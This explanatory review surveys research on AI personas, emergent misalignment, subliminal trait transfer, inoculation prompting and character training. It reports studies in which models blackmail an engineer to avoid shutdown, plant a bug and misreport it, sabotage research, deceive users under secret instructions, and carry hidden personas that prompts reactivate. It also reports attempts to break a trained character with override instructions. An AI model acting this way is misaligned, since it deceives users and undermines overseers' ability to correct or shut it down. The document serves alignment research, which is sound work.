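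The same study also has evidence for accumulation. It compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code in an educational setting. The insecure version pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers, as the inference account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. Ordinary chat data pushed slightly harder than the insecure code did. After full training, the educational models gave misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure ones (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%), so the control result that most favours the inference account did not replicate in this model.

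Other replications are also mixed. The study cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment mostly does not appear across open-weight models. However, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for persona features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for the Assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

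*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's whole range of personas, making them poorer and less distinct. Training the Assistant would then also alter the pirate and the scholar, which would be another kind of failure of separation. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests that misalignment can come from training a model against its own beliefs. It builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on invalid solutions to maths problems makes a model more inclined to evil. The inference account can accommodate this too, since the model could infer that a speaker who knowingly gives false answers is a liar.

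### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that has no apparent connection with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models:

1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
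2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students sometimes chose the teacher's animal, giving replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Numbers from a misaligned teacher could also make a student misaligned, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

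Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the effect occurred only when teacher and student were very similar networks, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. If the student were inferring something about the speaker, the numbers would have to contain evidence of an author who loves cats, and any capable model should be able to use it. Cloud also told the magazine that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

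Cloud and colleagues' theoretical results offer a better explanation. The basic argument is simple when teacher and student start from identical weights. Suppose training the teacher to like owls changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On a prompt about numbers, this changes its output by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output. Training the student to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

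$$\Delta^\top (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If Δ was a training step towards liking owls, moving partly along Δ makes the student like owls more. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, so the overlap can be negative. The argument only covers small changes and doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas Nief and colleagues only gave their teacher a prompt.

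The effect can be fragile. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A setting called the *rank* limits how complex that addition can be. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on which speaker the system prompt named. The table shows, for rank 32, how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves when the prompt identified them as Qwen, identified them as ChatGPT, or was empty.

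| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student model trained on the numbers under the name ChatGPT expressed a love of wolves when prompted as ChatGPT but almost never mentioned them when prompted as Qwen. In students trained as Qwen, Nief and colleagues then applied the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Applying the changes everywhere except that word produced very little of the effect.

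The student may attach the preference to any text that appears in both training and testing, rather than specifically to a persona called Qwen. Some preferences also passed when the system prompt was empty, and the effect then depended on the special tokens of the chat format. Names seem to work especially well, since a prompt that called the model Claude raised the wolf figure as high as 75.8%, while a prompt with no name never raised it above 13.4%. Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence about how models infer a speaker from content, but it suggests that fine-tuning can easily attach a trait to a speaker's name.

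### Explaining the behaviour in the prompt

In Betley and colleagues' educational control, a reason in the user's message seemed to stop the Assistant's character from changing. *Inoculation prompting* generalizes this idea. Before fine-tuning, a researcher adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then tests the model without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals. Every training reply had both habits, so the replies alone could not have taught the model to separate them.

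The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code didn't have this benefit, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

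*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and measures how well an instruction explains a reply *y* to a request *x* by

$$A = \log\frac{P_{\text{with}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{without}}(y\mid x)}$$

where the two probabilities are those that the model gives the reply before training, with the instruction in the prompt and without it. The effect on learning is easy to see for a single token. Training raises the token's score, before conversion to a probability, with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives it. If an instruction raises *p* from 1% to 90%, the force falls from 0.99 to 0.10, and the model has much less reason to change.

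Wichers and colleagues found the same relationship in a concurrent paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the better it generally prevented the model from learning that trait. In one test, they inoculated against brevity while training on replies that were brief and playful. The model learned almost as much playfulness as usual and almost no brevity.

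A speaker's name can also explain a trait in the training data, so that the model's default speaker picks up less of it. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish replies in capitals. Beginning each example with "You are Bob" reduced how much the model learned to reply in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. In Bob's case, at least, the model associated Spanish with Bob, and its default speaker mostly did not pick it up.

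### Personas that return with the right prompt

Inoculation often hides a persona instead of preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training prompts. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler. With the training instruction restored, they called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models that had no inoculation. Sometimes even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", triggered the persona.

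The educational control has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. If the teacher's request had fully explained the insecure code, the training should not have made GPT-4.1 misaligned in classroom contexts. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in contexts resembling the training data.

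The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* offers a rival explanation for inoculation. The model may learn to show the trait only when the instruction is present, so the trait does not appear when the test removes the instruction. If so, varying the instruction's wording during training should weaken inoculation, because the model would have no fixed phrase to rely on. The post reports that rewording often does weaken it considerably. But a model that learns a trait only for Bob is also learning a conditional rule, so the two explanations overlap. They differ mainly in whether the condition is a kind of speaker or a string of words.

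*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour in Qwen2.5 models. The best predictor was how closely a prompt's activations just before the reply resembled those from training. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. This suggests that the behaviour depends on something broader than the words, but the evidence is only correlational, and the relevant state could represent a speaker, a situation or a type of task. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that prompts resembling the inoculation instruction raised misalignment only after training on risky advice, so the prompts do not cause it on their own.

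Dubiński and colleagues found that training on the model's own replies, or including written reasoning in the training data, reduced these hidden personas. Adding this reasoning cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning often included an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have worked as a longer inoculation.

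### Why content and speaker change together

Fine-tuning shows which behaviours change together, but not whether they share a representation. A model might become malicious because it has inferred a malicious author, or because the same weights affect both its coding and its general behaviour. A joint change also doesn't show that the model couldn't have learned the content alone. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found separate linear representations for narrow and broad misalignment, and found that models learn the broad one by default. This suggests that a model can learn to give bad advice without taking on a bad character, but that ordinary training doesn't produce this result.

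A change may spread further when the trained persona is closer to the default one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measured this closeness as the distance between persona vectors. Training that brought another persona closer to the default made what the model later learned under that persona spread more widely. This would help explain why inoculation works, since an "evil assistant" is presumably far from the ordinary Assistant.

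Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread follows a regular pattern across Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. If *p* is how often the model shows a persona on the subject it was trained on, and *q* is how often it does so on other subjects, then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(q) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. With invented values of *a* = −1.5 and *b* = 1, a persona that appears in 50% of answers on the trained subject appears in 7% elsewhere, and one that appears in 93% appears in 50% elsewhere. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along this line, so it reduces the spread only by weakening the lesson.

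Training only the later layers made the line shallower for unsafe behaviour. In the example, halving *b* would cut the 50% to about 23% without weakening what the model learned about the trained subject. This fits the earlier finding that persona vectors have almost no effect in a model's last layers. Training only the later layers may change what the Assistant says about one subject while changing less of its character.

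## What the findings mean for character training

In the experiments on insecure code and bad advice, researchers trained the Assistant to say particular things, and its character also changed. Developers who train the character directly need to know which of the model's outputs the new character will affect, because the same network will also write villains, answer in Swahili and operate other software.

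### From a written description to a trained character

Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), researchers began with a list of traits written in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude wrote messages that would bring out each trait, for instance questions about values. It was then shown the traits, answered each message several times, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits. The researchers trained a preference model, a second network that scores answers, on these rankings and then used it to train Claude. No human rated the answers, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. They mostly chose broad traits over specific opinions, so that Claude could respond to people with different values.

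By 2026 the written description was much fuller. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and describes itself as crucial to training.

Companies do not publish their full methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version. They trained three small models to take on each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur. The method has three steps:

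1. *Constitution*: Write about ten statements in the character's voice. The humorous character's include "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. *Distillation*: Have a second model, the teacher, read the constitution and answer a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Then train it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
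3. *Introspection*: Have the newly trained model write 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, and train it on those.

The second step uses direct preference optimisation. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

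where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model now, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bracket measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer. It starts at 0, where the push towards that answer has a relative strength of 0.5. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, so by the time the bracket reaches 30 the push has fallen to about 0.05.

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the question doesn't vary between them. But they come from different models, so they also differ in whatever habits the teacher has. As with persona vectors, the comparison can't separate the speaker from everything else that differs.

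The third step is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. After distillation, a Llama model with a relaxed character wrote a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", a joke that wasn't in the constitution.

### How firmly the trained character holds

Maiya and colleagues first tested whether training had changed the character as a whole. They offered each model a choice between two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had another model work out which it had chosen. Training for a loving character also made the model less likely to choose opposing traits such as arrogance. After this training, the three models favoured much the same traits, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

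They then tried to break the character by adding instructions, such as telling the model to ignore role-play and answer as its real self. Models given a character through a system prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the full training was the most robust on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model wrote the second after the user asked for more. The table shows how reliably a classifier identified the intended character in the second reply (1 is perfect) and how often a judge found the fully trained model more coherent than the alternatives.

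| Model | In character, distillation only | In character, all three steps | More coherent than steering | More coherent than prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 94% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 82% | 57% |

The coherence figures may overstate how well the method works, because the same model was both teacher and judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and suggest using human raters.

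They also report that training for the loving character, and for one devoted to human flourishing, had little or no effect on general ability, but their results are more mixed. In Qwen, training for these two characters lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.4% and 47.9%, and raised accuracy on a test of resolving pronouns from 59.5% to about 70%. Both changes are far larger than the margin of error. The saboteur did worse on most of the tests, but its constitution includes instructions to mislead people, so a wrong answer may be a sign that the training worked.

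Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing a model's manner more than the content of its answers. When a user asks where to buy steroids, for example, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all decline, each in its own style. Yet the same method can change content when the character has different beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.3 70B as historical figures, which changed the model's truth readings and led it to defend the figures' errors. The model also reasoned consistently from those errors 70% of the time, twice as often as after ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers. Developers who write beliefs into a constitution should therefore expect training to affect more than tone.

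### One speaker or every speaker

Training the Assistant to be honest might change only that speaker, or it might change what the network does no matter who is speaking. These two outcomes would have quite different practical consequences.

| Use | If only the Assistant has changed | If every speaker has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The model can play a convincing liar, but a user can escape the training by assigning a character | Safeguards survive, but the liar is unconvincing |
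| Stories | Villains keep their vices | Villains soften and plots lose their conflict |
| Other languages | Honesty carries over only where the model uses much the same Assistant | Honesty carries over everywhere |
| Work with tools | Honesty may lapse when the task doesn't resemble a chat | Honesty holds throughout the task |

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides good evidence that training can attach a habit to a kind of speaker. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people, half with a helpful character and half with a dismissive one. In 2,000 stories of each kind, someone told the character not to do something, and the helpful character responded by talking about bees, the dismissive one by talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant took up the helpful character's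 habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. The preference reversed when a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, which shows that the network had learned both habits and favored the one that matched the kind of person it was writing as.

Values that developers train on purpose can be tied to a speaker too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved often when the AI was named Claude, so the name only partly determined whether the model acted on its values.

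A similar gap appeared in work with tools. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training against harmful behaviour used chats without tools. In fictional tests where the models could act alone, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the gap in training, which they say left the model to fall back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text. Performance on such tests improved faster when they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training chats, even though no chat required a tool. Because they made both changes together, the tool descriptions may not account for the whole effect.

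Training can close that gap if it teaches reasons. On three tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%, but examples that also discussed the AI's ethics lowered it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues then trained on chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the Assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these chats lowered the rate to around 1%, compared with 85 million tokens for the earlier approach. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. Training on advice to others thus improved how the model behaved when acting alone, although the Assistant was the speaker in both settings.

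*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's dispositions persist when it plays other characters. The researchers took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts, stopped each partway through, and had six chat models play the characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a consequential choice, they removed the description of the character's personality and motives, kept the name, location and factual memories, and asked the model to choose again. A judge labelled every choice on a five-step scale, with giving way at one end and "crossing a line" by force, threats, theft or deception at the other.

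Even without the character's description, the models made a choice the character would accept at about three quarters of the decision points that passed a check on the characters. The description changed the label to a fitting one in only 7% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. When a description called for crossing a line, the models did so 80% of the time with the description and 66% without it. Playing a character therefore made the models act more boldly, but they still stopped short one time in five. GPT-5.5 was the most cautious, crossing the line in 64% of such cases.

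The plots also lost much of their conflict. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 original works resolved their central tension. In one original script, a secretary accepts a deal that will save her cousin, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go, but the evidence for this is weaker than the endings suggest. Nobody was steering the replays towards a resolution, as an author would. Even without the description, the model could infer much of the character from the story so far, which may be why it still crossed the line 66% of the time. Finally, all six models tested were chat models, so the caution could come from pretraining instead of from the Assistant. Replaying the stories with a network before and after character training would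 show which.

The replays leave the central tension less resolved than the originals in both English and Chinese. But the English works are short stories and the Chinese ones are drama scripts, so language is not the only difference. Yoo and colleagues' Assistant Axes are more informative about languages, and suggest that a character trained in English should carry over well to Spanish and less reliably to Swahili. A developer could check this by giving the model the same moral dilemmas in each language before and after training.

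### Using persona representations during training

Activation capping edits a model's activations while it runs. Persona vectors can also help earlier, when developers choose training data or adjust the training itself. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who devised the vectors, used them to predict which data would give a model an unwanted trait. For each prompt *x<sub>i</sub>*, they compared the answer in the training data, *y<sub>i</sub>*, with the answer that the model would have given anyway, *y′<sub>i</sub>*:

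$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\bar h(x_i,y_i)-\bar h(x_i,y'_i)\right]\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *v* is the persona vector and *h̄* is the average activation over an answer. If the training answers have an average reading of 6 for sycophancy and the model's own answers have 2, the difference is 4, and training on those answers will probably make the model more sycophantic. The comparison matters because a question about flattery might raise both readings.

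Chen and colleagues trained models on the examples with high readings from a large collection of real chats, and this did strengthen the corresponding traits. A language-model judge had rated some of those examples harmless. Requests for romantic role-play tended to have high readings for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions had high readings for hallucination. To screen data this way, developers have to generate a new answer to every prompt, and they can only screen for traits they have thought of.

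Developers can also use the vectors to prevent a trait when they want to keep the data. In *preventative steering*, they add the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, throughout training and remove it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Inoculation prompting achieves much the same thing with words. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with preventative steering kept their good behaviour with little or no loss on MMLU, whereas subtracting the vector after training had lowered the score. But a general-knowledge test can miss other damage, as the experiments with incoherent text showed.

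*Counterfactual reflection training* works on what a model would say if someone interrupted it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. Start the model on one of 10,000 tasks and stop it at a random turn.
2. Ask it to reflect, for example with "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
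3. Have it write a reflection on the task with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution in view.
4. Remove the principles and train the model on the reflection alone.

The training never shows the model a better way to finish the task, and no one asks it to reflect during the tests. In one test, the model has to summarise the progress of an agent that failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. The model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is a full confession and 1 is presenting the bug as real. In a second test, the model is given a professional role and a secret instruction, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused the instruction and told the user about it. So honesty training on ordinary tasks also changed what the model did in an assigned role.

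After training, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more often while the model was reading the tests. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score on the first test rose from 0.07 to 0.22, nearly undoing the improvement. The same deletion left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On the second test, deleting 63 words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the increase was unrelated to the new training.

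The likely side effect is excessive suspicion. Every case in these two tests contains something to confess or expose, so a model that distrusted all its instructions would score very well. A fair test would include honest employers with unusual but legitimate requests.

### Better role models

If post-training selects a persona from those in the pretraining text, developers can also improve the personas available there. Marks and colleagues note that fiction has many bad examples for an AI, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and the model's training is unlikely to have rewarded it.

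They recommend adding stories about AIs that behave admirably, either to the pretraining text or in a separate stage before post-training. This matters most for traits that few fictional characters have, such as being comfortable with shutdown or with having no lasting memory. They cite Tice and colleagues, who found that more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in pretraining made the assistant behave better, and more descriptions of malicious AIs had the opposite effect.

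The same reasoning applies to ordinary training examples. If the Assistant should keep its system prompt confidential, Marks and colleagues advise training it to say that it can't discuss the prompt, rather than to claim that it doesn't know what the prompt contains. Training it to make that false claim would be evidence that the Assistant lies.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested the advice about stories by training models on documents about Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large, well-constructed set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories described a character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation.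 The researchers don't know whether the stories needed these scenes or whether any story about a kind AI would have been enough.

The role models don't have to be AIs, which makes them harder to control. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, GPT-4.1 learned from 6,000 stories, only 100 of which showed a helpful person responding to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The Assistant then gave harmful advice to 16% of rude users and to none of the polite ones. Kimi-K2.6 picked up a preference from stories that only hinted, through body language, that a helper liked or disliked spreadsheets. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the Assistant chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which the helper liked spreadsheets and 16% of the time after stories in which the helper disliked them.

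How much a character influences the Assistant seems to depend on how closely the character resembles it. When stories indicated a helper's university through objects such as a branded cup, the Assistant adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities 50% of the time and those of other helpers 22% of the time. In preliminary experiments, making the characters AIs instead of humans made no significant difference. The Assistant may therefore learn less from a story about a noble robot than from one about a patient, well-informed adviser.

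These results don't fit the persona selection model neatly. A story about two people gives no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and hardly anyone in the pretraining text responds to a prohibition by talking about bees. The researchers suggest instead that training links a habit to an internal state, and that similar states later trigger the habit. In most of their experiments, the Assistant wrote the stories as replies, which could have tied the habits to the Assistant. But a pretrained network that learned from the stories alone showed a similar pattern. The effect weakened when the researchers mixed in ordinary text.

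### Is the character only a mask?

All of these methods act on the Assistant, so they might leave the network's own motives unchanged. If the masked shoggoth picture is right, character training only makes the network better at playing the Assistant, and the network could stop playing it when the stakes were high enough. Passing more tests would be weak evidence that training had changed the network's motives, because a network that was only playing the Assistant well would pass them too.

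Marks and colleagues think post-training could give a network new goals, but they offer two reasons to doubt it. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the network already has, which would leave little room for new goals. Second, networks tend to reuse what they have already learned, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. A pretrained network can already represent people with all sorts of goals. Since post-training consists almost entirely of conversations that a helpful person could plausibly have, adapting one of those personas is the easy solution.

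They also looked for the network's own goals outside the chat format, where there is no Assistant to play. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual tags, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A pretrained network behaves the same way, and this shows no sign of hidden goals. But the Assistant and the network aren't completely separate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a document of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though the document contained no assistant turn. Like the coin-flip result, this could mean either that the Assistant's values spread to other speakers or that the network has similar values of its own.

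The reply is weakest for the most heavily trained models. Reinforcement learning has taught networks that started from random weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so it can create goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Reflection training provides some evidence that the persona is more than a very thin mask, since removing the ethical concepts from the model's activations eliminated most of the honesty it had gained on one test. But a network with other motives could still use those concepts to play the persona.

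### Judging character by interview

Asking a model about itself would be a convenient way to check a trained character, if the answers were informative. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using four open models that either filled in questionnaires about risk or performed tasks that involved taking risks. They steered the models in both settings with the same directions at the same strength, and compared the effects with those of random directions.

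| Source of the direction | Changed self-description | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking or other personality | in 31 of 40 cases | in 0 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices in the tasks | no more than random directions | in 16 of 16 cases |

Directions from explicit instructions about the task weakly affected both behaviour and self-description. Their effect on behaviour came mostly from cues in the wording, particularly words about quantity, and fell to 32% of its original size when the researchers removed those cues. By adding one direction for behaviour and another for self-description, the researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse. These combinations worked 77% of the time.

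A model that calls itself careful may therefore be reckless, and training could improve its self-description without improving its conduct. This is a particular concern for the introspection step in *Open Character Training*, which trains models on thousands of self-descriptions. The paper tested how the models wrote their answers, but not what they did when their actions had consequences.

The characters in *ANIMASK* had the same problem. One character, Isolde, places her own supremacy above any moral limit. She affirmed this in every interview and received full marks for it, but then backed away from a forceful act that her description called for. Across 546 combinations of character and model, the interview score for traits was nearly unrelated to how often the description changed the character's choices.

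Even so, what a model says and what it does can change together. Among models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on constitution documents, those that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also tended to blackmail less. Reflection training improves a model's behavior even though it trains only what the model says. Kocielnik and colleagues studied only risk-taking, and they used steering, whereas training can change two separate directions at once. The reflections also concerned a task the model was in the middle of, while a questionnaire asks about risk in general.

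The wording of interview questions also matters, since Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Developers could ask the model both questions partway through a real task, then let it continue and compare its answers with its next action. Repeating this while the model plays another character would show whether the trained values are specific to the Assistant.
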